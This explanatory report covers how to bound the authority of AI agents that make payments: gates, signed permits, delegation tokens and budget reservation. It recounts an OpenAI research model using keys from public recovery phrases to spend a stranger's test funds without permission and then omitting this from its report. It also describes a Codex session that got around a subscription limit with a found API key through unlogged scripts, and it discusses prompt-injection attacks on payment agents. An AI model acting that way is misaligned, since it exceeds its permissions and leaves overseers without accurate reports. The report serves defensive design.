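# AI Agents That Can Spend Money: Bounded Authority, Proof Obligations and Fresh Verdicts

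## How an AI agent comes to spend money, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions and calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or an email. An economic-action agent is one whose tools can move money, trade, or create a financial commitment. The model only writes text and has no direct access to the bank account. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a function and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model reads the request and executes it, and what that software does between those two steps determines whether money leaves the account.

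*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such agents, sorts them into four levels by how much people delegate to them. Agents at the lowest level only make recommendations. Those at the second level execute pre-approved kinds of transaction within strict limits, and those at the third work under a general policy that people review from time to time. Agents at the highest level manage a whole portfolio without anyone reviewing individual transactions.

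Consumer products are still low on this scale. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which opened to some American subscribers in November 2026, asks the user to approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint scan. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits. Mastercard already offers developers early access to a tool that lets agents pay without approval for each payment. PSM's *Mastercard представила інструмент для автоматизованих платежів ШІ-агентів* describes a demonstration in which a marketing agency set a task and a budget, and its agent then made nine payments to two providers without individual approval. Volumes are still small, as Mastercard's management acknowledged in an earnings call covered by The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce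 partnership*, but they are growing from week to week.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, an agent at the top of the scale, accidentally gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token. Its developer, Nik Pash, described the accident in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash. Pash had given the agent a wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and access to trading. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and assigned 5% of the supply to its wallet. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged in its replies. One of them wrote that an uncle had caught tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, then worth a little over $300. The agent bought about $300 worth of tokens, then sent its whole balance of about 52 million.

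The tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and about $442,000 after the story had spread and pushed up the price, according to ITC.ua's Ukrainian-language report *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*. The recipient sold them all in about 15 minutes. There were few buyers, so the selling drove the price down and brought in only about $40,000.

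According to the developer, pashpashpash, the agent misjudged what its own wallet held. Its previous session had crashed, and the new one started without the old conversation. The agent reread its logs and recovered the habit of giving, but not the fact that the wallet already held the 5% allocation. When it checked the balance after the purchase, it saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all. The developer found no sign of an attack. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the case as *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), but on the developer's account the agent understood the request well enough. Observers suspected a decimal error, and ITC.ua reports one user's guess that the agent's software took millions of tokens for thousands. The developer's account deserves more weight because it draws on the logs.

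The remedy is the same either way. A program between the agent and the wallet that refused any transfer worth more than $500 would have stopped this one and let the usual gifts through, without having to detect why the sum was wrong. Infobae lists transfer limits among the ordinary safeguards that were missing. A list of approved recipients would not have helped, since the agent was meant to pay strangers. The program would have had to value the tokens itself, because the agent's figure for the transfer was $300, and a limit that relied on that figure would have let it pass.

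### The path of one payment

Most firms want an agent for more routine work. For example, a small firm in the euro area might use one to pay supplier invoices. The owner has issued a grant, which is a record of what the agent may do. It lists the approved suppliers, limits payments to €5,000 each and €10,000 per day, and expires at the end of 31 December. Invoice 204, from one of those suppliers, is for €4,800. The payment goes through five steps.

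1. The owner asks the agent to pay the invoices due this week.
2. The agent opens invoice 204, and the model writes a tool call with the supplier's account number, the amount of €4,800 and the reference 204. So far this is only text.
3. The call arrives at the gate, a program outside the model that every protected tool call must pass. The gate compares the call with the grant and records a verdict: accept, reject, or cannot decide.
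4. If the verdict is accept, the gate hands the call to the tool that holds the bank credentials, and the tool sends a payment order to the firm's bank.
5. The bank executes the order and the money reaches the supplier's account. This is settlement.

Step 4 is the last point at which the firm can withhold the money on its own. Article 80 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the payment services law known as PSD2, bars a payer from revoking an order once the payer's bank has received it. After that, the firm needs the bank's agreement to revoke it. PSD2's successor rules will probably not apply before the first half of 2028, according to the timetable in *Impact of PSD3* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance. This report uses "commit" for the moment when an action takes effect and nobody can withhold it any longer.

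The legal deadline for revoking a payment order is earlier when a firm pays through a payment initiation service, a company that places orders with the customer's bank on the customer's behalf. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer can no longer revoke such an order after consenting to its initiation. If a firm dates an order for a later day, it may revoke the order until the end of the business day before. A firm that has no urgent reason to pay today can therefore give itself more time to revoke the order by dating it ahead.

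The receiving bank must credit or reject an instant transfer within ten seconds of receiving the order, according to Payment Expert (2026). Checks therefore have to come before the order. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to offer payers one such check, which compares the payee's name with the account number. The payer gets the result before initiating the payment, according to the ECB's *Instant Payments Regulation* page, so the gate can act on a mismatch.

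Holding a payment back is also the only way to control it, because a payment can't be tried out first. *Kairos* (2026) describes a design for a monitor on all of an agent's input and output. If the agent edits a file, the monitor can apply the edit to a private copy and discard the copy later. It can't do this with an effect on an outside party, so it can only delay the effect. An agent that needs the bank's answer before its next step must wait, but otherwise it can carry on with other work. If the gate refuses a payment, it has to notify the agent, or the agent may mark invoice 204 as paid in the firm's books.

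### The model proposes, the gate authorizes

The central rule is that the model may propose any payment, but only the gate can authorize one. Nothing the model writes counts as permission, including a sentence such as "the owner has approved this". The model reads invoices and emails from outsiders, so its output may reflect what they want. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) adds that letting the model set its own limits would be circular, since the text that corrupted the payment could corrupt the limits as well. Model output must not serve as permission indirectly either. If the agent itself had added an account number to the approved list after reading an email, a gate that checked payments against that list would be comparing one piece of model output with another.

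The rule dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They built on five principles that Saltzer had drawn the year before from Multics, an early time-sharing system, according to *Security Design Principles* (2012). One of the eight is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object, with a guarded door.

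Gating every payment is hard because an agent can bypass a gate on the payment tool if it also controls a browser that is logged in to the bank, or can read the bank's key from a file. *Kairos* raises this objection to gates on tool calls in general, since they check only the actions that an agent declares. The payment credentials must therefore be stored where only the gated tool can use them.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted access to depend on permission rather than on the absence of a prohibition. A mistake in a list of permitted payees tends to block a good payment and prompt a complaint, while a mistake in a list of forbidden payees lets a bad payment through, perhaps unnoticed. They were wary, too, of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Stale approvals, discussed later in this report, raise the same concern.

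Common software for building agents leaves this check to whoever assembles the agent. Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of two widely used frameworks, LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three restrict which tools the model can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before executing it. Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that redirected a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain executed it. ScopeGate, a gate Mellafe Zuvic wrote for the study, refused the identical call because the account was not on the operator's list.

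ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of evasions. An attacking model that received the reason for each refusal made 29 unauthorized attempts over 40 rounds, and none got through. These are small tests by the gate's own author. An earlier prototype accepted an amount of "NaN", the value that computers use for "not a number". It checked whether the amount was above the ceiling, and that comparison is always false for NaN. The repaired version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

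### Four security terms

A signature is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the keyholder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a record. Changing €4,800 to €4,900 in the record changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second record with the same hash.

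*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) combines the two. The gate writes each proposed action in a standard form, computes its hash, and signs a permit that contains the hash. The program that executes actions runs each one only with a valid permit for that exact action. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 direct calls without a permit failed, as did all 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a new action. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds on a desktop-class machine, so speed is not a good reason to leave the gate out. The paper also reports a "coverage" of 0.9993, which by its definition would mean that a few executions ran without a permit. That fits badly with the other results, and Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed requests in the test set-up.

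A nonce is an identifier that may be used only once. The gate records each nonce it receives and rejects any that appears again. The 1975 paper describes an earlier form of this idea, in which the user has a list of passwords on paper and crosses off each one after using it.

A trusted component is a part of the system that the other parts rely on to be correct, so its failure would go uncaught. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing agent permissions with a mathematically verified core, acknowledges a limit to its guarantees. Its monitor checks that a human approval exists and that the agent has not already used it up, but not whether the reviewer judged well. If the owner of the firm approves a fraudulent invoice, the monitor will allow the payment even when it works perfectly.

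### Where bad payments come from

A payment that the firm would regret can have five different sources.

1. The agent makes a mistake. It reads €4,800 as €48,000, or takes a balance for a purchase as Lobstar Wilde did. The €5,000 limit catches the large errors. An error that turns €4,800 into €4,900 stays within the grant.

2. Someone plants text for the agent to read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A line in the invoice announces that the supplier has changed banks. *ToolFence* (2026) works through such a case: the user has authorized one payment of $100 to a company called BillPay, a tool returns data with the name Mallory in it, and the monitor denies the resulting call because the payee does not match. Models do fall for this. In a comparison of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic reports, cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in about 60% of trials on average, and flagship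 models in about 19%.

3. A provider has other interests. The firm did not write the model, the tools or the payment service. A toolmaker might earn a commission on the costlier of two payment routes, and somebody might have tampered with the model before the firm ever installed it. For the call itself the gate need not know which: it refuses an unapproved account whether the cause is a poisoned model or a poisoned invoice.

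4. The facts change. The gate accepts invoice 204 at ten o'clock, the supplier cancels it at five past, and the payment runs at ten past. Neither the agent nor the gate was wrong at the time.

5. One authorization pays twice. The connection drops just after the order leaves for the bank, the agent sees no confirmation, and it sends the order again.

Mistakes, planted text and self-interested providers often produce a call with something visibly wrong in it, such as a strange account or an amount that is too high. A call that pays a cancelled invoice or repeats an order can look entirely normal. If an agent makes the same €4,800 payment twice, each payment is under the €5,000 limit and the €9,600 total is under the daily limit of €10,000, so a gate that only compares calls with this grant will accept both.

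## Bounded authority: what a grant lets the agent do

The firm's grant lists the approved suppliers, two spending limits and an end date. It leaves open which bank account the agent may draw on, and whether the agent may pass the work to another agent. An agent has bounded authority when its grant limits the action, payee, amount, total, time and further delegation, and the gate enforces those limits. Each limit needs its own field, because the gate can only compare what a call contains with what the grant states. A complete version of the firm's grant would look like this:

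| Field | In the firm's grant | A call that the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send a payment order | Setting up a direct debit |
| Resource | The firm's current account | A payment from the savings account |
| Payee | Account numbers of the approved suppliers | Invoice 204, paid to a "new" account |
| Amount | €5,000 per payment, €10,000 per day | €48,000 instead of €4,800 |
| Expiry | End of 31 December | The same payment on 1 January |
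| Holder | The invoice agent, identified by its key | The same call from the firm's marketing agent |
| Delegation | None | The same call from a helper that the invoice agent has started |

A call has to satisfy every row. The payee field should hold account numbers rather than names, because a fraudster can print a supplier's name above any account number.

### Identity, instructions and ability

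The gate uses an agent's identity to look up its grant, but identity does not determine whether the agent may make a particular payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, point out that policies based on identity or role commonly give an agent its tools for a whole session. An agent that reads a forged invoice halfway through keeps all its tools because its identity has not changed.

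An instruction in the prompt, such as "pay only approved suppliers", is worth including because it makes a wrong call less likely. But it works only by influencing the model, and the text of a forged invoice can influence the model too.

An agent's ability is everything it can do with the credentials it can access. This can be much wider than its authority, because a bank or blockchain checks the credential and never receives the firm's grant.

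In June 2026, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family spent test currency from a stranger's wallet. Its task was to update a crypto trading prototype and deploy contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Deployment costs a fee in Sepolia's own currency, which has no market value. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company had not supplied a funded wallet or given the model permission to spend from an account it found by itself.

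The model first tried faucets, which hand out test currency for free. When that failed, it turned to publicly known recovery phrases, from which anyone can compute the corresponding wallets' keys. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* recounts that the model checked 362 addresses, chose one that held enough for the fee, and signed the deployment with that wallet's key. The network charged the fee to the wallet. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning, in which it asked whether using the funds was ethical and decided that they were "effectively abandoned". The model left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI found the incident three months later, while reviewing earlier activity.

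The loss was trivial, but the case shows why a grant needs separate fields for action and resource. Protos reports that the model was allowed to deploy contracts if it found no existing ones. It did not have permission to use that wallet. If a grant names only the action, the agent has to decide whose money to spend on it.

A gate on a payment tool would not have stopped the model, because it computed the key and sent the transaction directly over the internet. To prevent this, a firm has to block the agent's direct internet access, so that it can send transactions only through the gated tool. OpenAI has since added safeguards against live internet access in such tasks, and monitoring that alerts its security staff if a model gets access anyway.

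Sometimes an agent can spend money because its owner left a key where the agent could read it. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent Codex describes dividing a large job among ten sessions. When one session reached the user's subscription limit, it wrote scripts that called the pay-per-use service instead, using a key from a configuration file in its working folder. In one day it sent 1,917 requests, which cost about $453, and the account recharged automatically from the user's card three times. The bill for July came to $812.47, although the user had set a spending limit of $600. Codex's own log showed none of these calls because they came from separate programs that the agent had started.

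None of those 1,917 requests looked like a payment. An owner who wants to know what an agent could spend therefore has to check every key that can incur charges, not only the bank and wallet tools.

### A permission for each call

It is safer to keep lasting keys away from the agent and issue a short-lived permission for each call. The idea is old. Capability systems, which Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966, give a program an unforgeable reference to each thing it may use. Macaroons, which researchers at Google published in 2014, are tokens with restrictions that any holder can add to but nobody can remove.

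AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, applies the idea to tool calls. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model checks it against the owner's policy. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

Here j is the token's identifier, u the agent, a the action, r the resource, i the agent's declared purpose and s the session. θ is the agent's trust score when the engine issued the token, q the time of issue, e the expiry and b the number of calls the token allows. P lists other permissions that the agent must already hold, G lists groups of permissions that it may not combine, and ρ points to the record of the decision. In the sample banking policy, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already have a valid balance-checking token to get it.

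The signature covers all thirteen fields, so nobody can raise b or extend the expiry e without invalidating the token. Because the signature can't reflect anything that happens after the engine issues the token, the gateway directly in front of the tools must look up whether the token has since been revoked and how many of its calls remain, and compare e with the current time. It also checks that the agent presenting the token is u and that the call matches a and r.

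The purpose i is a weaker constraint than it looks because the model supplies it, and a corrupted model can supply "pay_bill" as easily as an uncorrupted one. The field does stop the agent from using a token issued for one purpose for another, which is all Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao claim for it.

Because b counts calls rather than euros, and none of the thirteen fields holds a payee or an amount, a firm that pays invoices would have to enforce its €5,000 limit somewhere else. The policy engine checks whether the payee's account number came from a trusted source before it issues a token. But the gateway later compares only the action and the resource, so the design relies on the software in between to submit the same payee and amount that the engine received. Fatmi's permits avoid this assumption because they contain a hash of the exact call.

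The trust score can block legitimate work. It starts at 0.8 by default, and each anomaly, including a refused call, multiplies it by 0.7. One refusal lowers it to 0.56, but the sample policy requires 0.8 for a payment. Each normal outcome raises the score by only one hundredth of its remaining distance from 1, so the agent would need 79 of them before it could pay again. Anyone who can plant text that provokes a single refused call could delay the firm's payments for a while. That is better than a stolen payment, but an owner should set these numbers deliberately.

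Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models, running each condition once, and it reduced the share of successful attacks for both. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded in the 949 cases from AgentDojo or the 1,054 from InjecAgent, two collections of tasks with planted instructions. These results are for the whole system, including the check on where an account number came from, so they do not show how much the token fields contribute on their own.

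### Passing authority on

An agent with a large task may start helper agents and want them to make some of the calls. AgentCap allows this only if the helper's token is no stronger than the agent's own. With the helper's values marked by a prime, and d for the number of further times that someone may pass the token on, the rule is:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When an agent delegates a token, the action and resource stay the same, the call budget can't increase, the expiry can't be later, and the remaining depth d must decrease. Suppose the owner had allowed two steps of delegation, and the invoice agent held a token for one call until 10:00:30, with d = 2. It could give a helper a token for one call until 10:00:20, with d = 1. That helper could delegate once more, with d = 0, and the chain would end there. The rule is transitive, so no agent further down can have more authority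 than the first.

Each agent signs the token it passes on. When a helper makes a call, the gateway follows the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. At every step, it checks the signature, the limits and whether the token has been revoked, without relying on earlier results. Delegation works only within one session. Agents can exchange messages across sessions, but these messages don't transfer permission.

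Because the rule requires the same resource, an agent that may pay twenty suppliers can't use it to create a token for just one of them. AgentCap's delegation tokens have an optional field for a "behavioral bound", but the rule has no term that narrows the payee. A macaroon would allow that added restriction. The rule also compares each helper only with its parent, not with other helpers. An agent with a budget of three calls could therefore give three to each of two helpers, and both tokens would satisfy b′ ≤ b. Whether the pair can then make six calls depends on how the gateway counts calls.

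### Invoice 204 in eight checks

*AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, includes limits on money in its policies. Its gate runs eight checks in a fixed order. In the invoice example, account numbers replace blockchain addresses, and payment networks replace blockchains. Suppose the account holds €20,000, the owner wants at least €8,000 to stay in it, and the agent has made payments under this policy before. The agent submits invoice 204 at ten in the morning.

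1. Amount per payment: €4,800 is below the limit of €5,000.
2. Time window: the policy allows payments from 08:00 to 18:00.
3. Payee: the supplier's account number is on the list.
4. Network: the list includes ordinary euro transfers.
5. Method: the list includes "transfer".
6. First payment: the policy sends an agent's first payment to the owner, but this is not the first.
7. Minimum balance: €15,200 would remain, which is more than €8,000.
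8. Budgets: the day's total would be €4,800, and the weekly and monthly totals are also within their limits.

The gate approves the payment without human review. If the invoice had been for €5,200, the payment would have failed the first check, and AESP would have sent it to the owner for review instead of rejecting it. This keeps unusual but legitimate payments possible, but it also lets an attacker flood the owner with requests. In Wang's example, the owner receives 50 requests in 30 minutes and may then start approving them without reading. Wang acknowledges that AESP does not yet limit the rate of requests.

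The gate reads the payee and amount from the transaction it is about to sign, not from what the agent declares, so Lobstar Wilde's wrong figure would not have affected the check. AESP does not convert between currencies, though, so a policy would have covered the transfer only if the developer had set a limit denominated in the token being sent. Otherwise, the developer would have had to approve the transfer.

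Two of the checks are weaker than their names suggest. The sixth applies to the agent's first payment under a policy, not to its first payment to each supplier, so once the agent has paid anyone, it can pay a newly added supplier without review. The gate skips the third check if the payee list is empty, which lets the agent pay anyone. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that access should depend on permission, an empty list would let the agent pay no one.

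Wang hypothesizes that the eight checks will block at least 90% of unauthorized transactions while stopping or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones. Wang has a plan for testing this, but for now the case for AESP rests on its design.

### Adding a policy can only widen authority

An agent in AESP may have several policies, and the gate approves a payment if any one of them permits it. Let A(π) be the set of payments that policy π permits at a given moment. An agent with policies π₁ to πₙ may then make any payment in the union

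A(π₁) ∪ A(π₂) ∪ … ∪ A(πₙ)

A new policy adds a set to this union. It cannot remove anything from it.

Suppose an owner becomes worried about one supplier and adds a policy that caps payments to that supplier at €1,000. The owner may be surprised that the cap has no effect, because the original policy still permits €5,000. The owner has to change the original policy.

A careless addition can do more damage. Say the owner adds a policy for the December rent, with a limit of €12,000 per payment, but forgets to enter the landlord's account number. This leaves the payee list empty, so the policy permits payments to anyone. A forged version of invoice 204 with a stranger's account number fails the third check under the supplier policy but passes under the rent policy. The rent policy would have been harmless if the owner had entered the landlord's account, because a payment must pass all the checks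 of a single policy. The agent can't combine the rent policy's higher limit with the supplier policy's payee list.

Wang chose the rule so that each policy grants one specific permission, such as paying a certain vendor up to a certain sum. The owner can read each policy by itself, and deleting one removes only what it alone allowed. The drawback is that the most generous policy determines whether a payment is allowed. AESP tries to limit this risk by requiring the owner's approval for changes that widen authority. Raising a limit, widening the agent's general scope or clearing the payee list requires a fingerprint or face scan. Adding a payee, extending the expiry or lowering the minimum balance requires an ordinary confirmation. This ranking seems wrong in one respect for a firm that pays invoices, because a fraudster with a forged invoice needs the firm to accept a new account number,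 and that change gets the lighter check.

A firm could instead put its most important limits into conditions that every payment must meet, whichever policy permits it. AgentCap has rules of this kind, which can forbid an agent from holding certain permissions together. Adding such a rule reduces the agent's authority.

### Approving one exact payment

An owner can approve one exact payment or give the agent a standing grant, which covers payments the owner has not seen. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, supports both. Its signed records are called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers how the agent pays and goes to the payment companies. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines an open and a closed form of each.

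An open mandate contains conditions. The firm's owner might sign one that lets the agent spend up to €300 on toner this week at either of two shops. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase, for example three cartridges for €264. The merchant signs the contents of the checkout, and the closed mandates contain a hash of that signed record, so the agent can't use them for a different basket.

If the owner is present, they see the final details of the purchase and sign the closed mandates. Otherwise, the owner signs open mandates in advance and the agent signs the closed ones later. An open mandate must include the agent's public key so that no other agent can use it, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that leaves time for the task. The merchant and the payment companies always receive a closed mandate. If the agent signed it, they also need the open one and must check that the purchase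 meets the owner's conditions, because the agent's signature only identifies the purchase it chose and adds no authority.

In this arrangement, the gate is partly outside the firm, at the merchant and at the company that supplies the payment credential. Either can decline to rely on the conditions and ask the owner to approve the exact purchase. AP2 requires ordinary deterministic code for these checks, even where a merchant uses a language model to communicate. It also prohibits using a language model in the software that shows the owner a mandate and collects the signature. The current specification doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so a firm that needs it would have to add something like AgentCap's rule.

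Since September 2019, European law has required the authentication of a remote electronic payment to be linked to a specific amount and payee (PSD2, Article 97). Under Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the bank must make the payer aware of both, and the authentication code must be specific to them. Any change to the amount or payee invalidates the code. If someone changes the account number on invoice 204 after the owner has approved the payment, the code no longer works.

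The rule covers less than AP2's hash does, because it ties the code to the amount and payee but not to an invoice number or a list of goods. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the payees, but the article does not cover how the total is divided among them. The same regulation also allows something like a standing grant. Under Article 13, a bank may skip strong authentication (a check with two independent factors, such as a phone and a fingerprint) for payees on a list the customer has created. But it must apply strong authentication whenever the customer creates or changes that list. A change of payee therefore gets the stricter check, which is the reverse of AESP's ranking.

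### When the owner approves one payment and refuses another

Owners can approve part of a request and refuse the rest. For example, an owner shown two invoices may approve invoice 204 and refuse invoice 205. The system then has to pay 204 and leave 205 unpaid, and it can fail at either. A gate that refused every payment would prevent the forbidden ones but also block the approved ones.

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of failure. The researchers gave three models 100 cases each from a simulated retail business, with actions such as cancelling an order or changing an address. They ran each case twice from the same starting point, once with the tested action approved and once with it refused. They judged the outcome by the state of the business records rather than by what the model reported.

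The models carried out 293 of the 300 approved actions and none of the 300 refused ones. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all of them. In cases with a mixed batch of decisions, the models completed 28 of 30, and both failures were GPT-6.1-Sol's. In one of its unfinished cases, GPT-6.1-Sol cancelled the first order and then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. In another, the model found a price difference and asked the user to confirm it, which was not a mistake, since a careful clerk might have done the same.

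The zero is encouraging, but with 100 refusals per model, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. Deng and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult cases, so the numbers do not estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

The software around the models did worse. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a framework for building agents, the researchers had models propose two cancellations at once. When the user's approvals for both arrived together, the framework carried out only one cancellation, in all three tasks and with all three models. When they arrived separately, it carried out both. CrewAI, another framework, lost 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it had stored the approvals.

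Deng and colleagues found a more serious kind of error in public workflows for n8n, a tool that connects programs into automatic sequences. In four of 59 comparable workflows, the protected action went ahead after the user had clicked "Reject". Three never checked which button the user had clicked. The fourth followed its branch for rejections, but that branch wrote "Approved" into the status field.

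A firm should therefore store a separate decision for each payment, with its payee, amount and invoice number, instead of a general "yes" that the model has to interpret. It should also record refusals. Suppose invoice 205 is for €5,100 from an approved supplier. It exceeds the €5,000 limit, so the gate asks the owner, who refuses it. If the agent then proposes two payments of €2,550, each is within the standing grant, and together with invoice 204 they come to €9,900, which is below the daily limit. A gate that checks only whether a policy permits each payment will approve both. To enforce the refusal, the gate has to check for refusals before it checks any grant, and has to recognize that both payments are for invoice 205.

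## Budgets that hold across many payments and many agents

The €5,000 limit in the firm's grant applies to one payment at a time. Under that limit alone, an agent working from forged invoices could move €50,000 in ten payments of €5,000. The daily limit of €10,000 stops it after the second payment.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce than a limit on each payment. Two copies of the gate can check an account number against the approved list at the same moment and both get the right answer, because the answer does not depend on other payments. But whether another €4,000 fits within the daily budget depends on everything the firm has already paid that day. The remaining budget is state shared by all the agents, and each payment reduces it.

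The firm also has to define "day". If the limit resets at midnight, an agent can pay €10,000 at 23:55 and another €10,000 at 00:05. Wang's AESP avoids this by applying its daily limit to the preceding 24 hours and its weekly limit to the preceding seven days, although its monthly limit follows the calendar.

### How two correct checks overspend

Suppose the owner has changed the grant to allow delegation, and the invoice agent has started two helpers, A and B. The firm has already spent €4,000 of the day's €10,000 budget, and each helper has a €4,000 invoice to pay.

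1. Helper A's call arrives. The gate reads the day's total, finds €6,000 left, and accepts.
2. Helper B's call arrives before the gate has recorded A's payment. The gate reads the same total, finds the same €6,000, and accepts again.
3. Both payments go out, and the day ends at €12,000.

The firm's records may not show the error. If the gate adds each €4,000 payment to the old total of €4,000, it writes €8,000 twice, and the day's spending appears to be within the limit.

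Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this race with language model calls instead of payments. Three helpers shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a US cent. Each helper checked the budget, waited for the model's answer, and then recorded the call's cost of 23 units. While one waited, the others passed the check on the same balance. In all 30 trials, the three calls went through and cost 69 units in total. The trials were nearly identical repeats, so they demonstrate the fault but don't measure how often it occurs in practice. The same faulty code stayed within budgets of 69 and 100 units because those budgets could cover all three calls. A firm that tests its agents with a generous budget could therefore miss the problem.

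### Reserving the money first

The remedy is to check the budget and set the money aside in a single step that nothing can interrupt. Programmers call such a step atomic. The gate accepts a payment only if

spent + reserved + new payment ≤ limit

For helper A, this gives €4,000 + €0 + €4,000 = €8,000, so the gate reserves €4,000. For helper B, it gives €4,000 + €4,000 + €4,000 = €12,000, so the gate refuses, even though A's payment has not gone out yet. AESP works this way and would send B's payment to the owner for review. If the owner approved it, AESP would reserve that money too.

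When Khan added a lock and made each helper reserve its estimated cost first, no trial went over budget. But only one helper in each trial could make its call, because two reservations at the estimated 31 units exceed the budget of 60. Two calls at the actual cost of 23 would have fitted. Invoices don't have this problem, since the firm knows the amount in advance.

A reservation does not limit how fast an agent spends. Wang points out that an attacker can queue payments for the moment the permitted hours begin and use up the day's remaining budget within seconds. Spending stays within the budget, but the owner has no time to react.

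In AESP, if the signing module returns a signed transaction, the reservation becomes a debit and the money counts as spent. If signing fails, the gate releases the reservation and the money becomes available again. Once a signed transaction has left the module, the gate must not release the money, even if the agent reports that the payment failed, because anyone who holds a signed blockchain transaction can broadcast it. A corrupted agent could keep a signed transaction for €4,000, report a failure, spend the released €4,000 on something else, and then broadcast the first transaction.

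Under this rule, a transaction uses up budget even if the agent never broadcasts it. The limit also applies to the amount signed in a day, which may differ from the amount that leaves the account that day. An agent that saved up signed transactions for three days could broadcast €30,000 at once, unless the transactions expired first.

### Dividing a budget among helpers

AgentCap's delegation rule compares each helper only with its parent, so it does not by itself cap total spending. With €6,000 left in the day's budget, two helpers could each receive a limit of €6,000 and together bring the day's spending to €16,000.

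The helpers' limits b₁ to bₙ must instead add up to no more than the parent has left:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b

AESP keeps a whole tree of helper agents within the limits of the agent at the top. It reserves each helper's limit out of the parent's remaining budget and debits every helper's payment from the parent.

Even this rule can fail if a parent takes money back too early. Suppose that on a new day the agent gives helpers A and B €5,000 each. B pays an invoice for €5,000. A sends an order for €5,000, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent eventually concludes that A has crashed, takes back A's €5,000 and gives it to B, which pays another invoice. Then the bank executes A's order. The firm has now paid €15,000, even though the limits never added up to more than €10,000.

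Waiting longer would not solve this, because the agent still could not tell an order that never reached the bank from one whose confirmation is late.

### A rule that accounts for every euro

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, designed a protocol for this problem. (This is Chu Wang, not the Jian Sheng Wang who designed AESP.) The protocol puts every unit of a budget in exactly one of six places, so that at every moment

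available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + forfeited = issued

Money is in transit while one agent is handing it to another. It is reserved when the system has set it aside for a payment that has certainly not gone out, and quarantined when the payment may have gone out. It is forfeited when the owner has given up on it because nobody can establish what happened to it.

Here is invoice 204, for €4,800, on a day when the firm has already spent €4,000:

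| Event | Available | In transit | Reserved | Quarantined | Spent | Forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| The agent hands €5,000 to a helper | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| The helper accepts it | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| The helper reserves €4,800 | 1,200 | 0 | 4,800 | 0 | 4,000 | 0 |
| The system clears the order for sending | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 0 |
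| A signed receipt arrives | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8,800 | 0 |

Each row adds up to €10,000. If the receipt never arrives, the €4,800 stays in quarantine until someone resolves the matter or the owner forfeits it.

A ledger can balance even when a payment was never recorded. The protocol's second rule therefore requires every payment made to match exactly one entry that is quarantined, spent or forfeited, and not to exceed the amount reserved for it.

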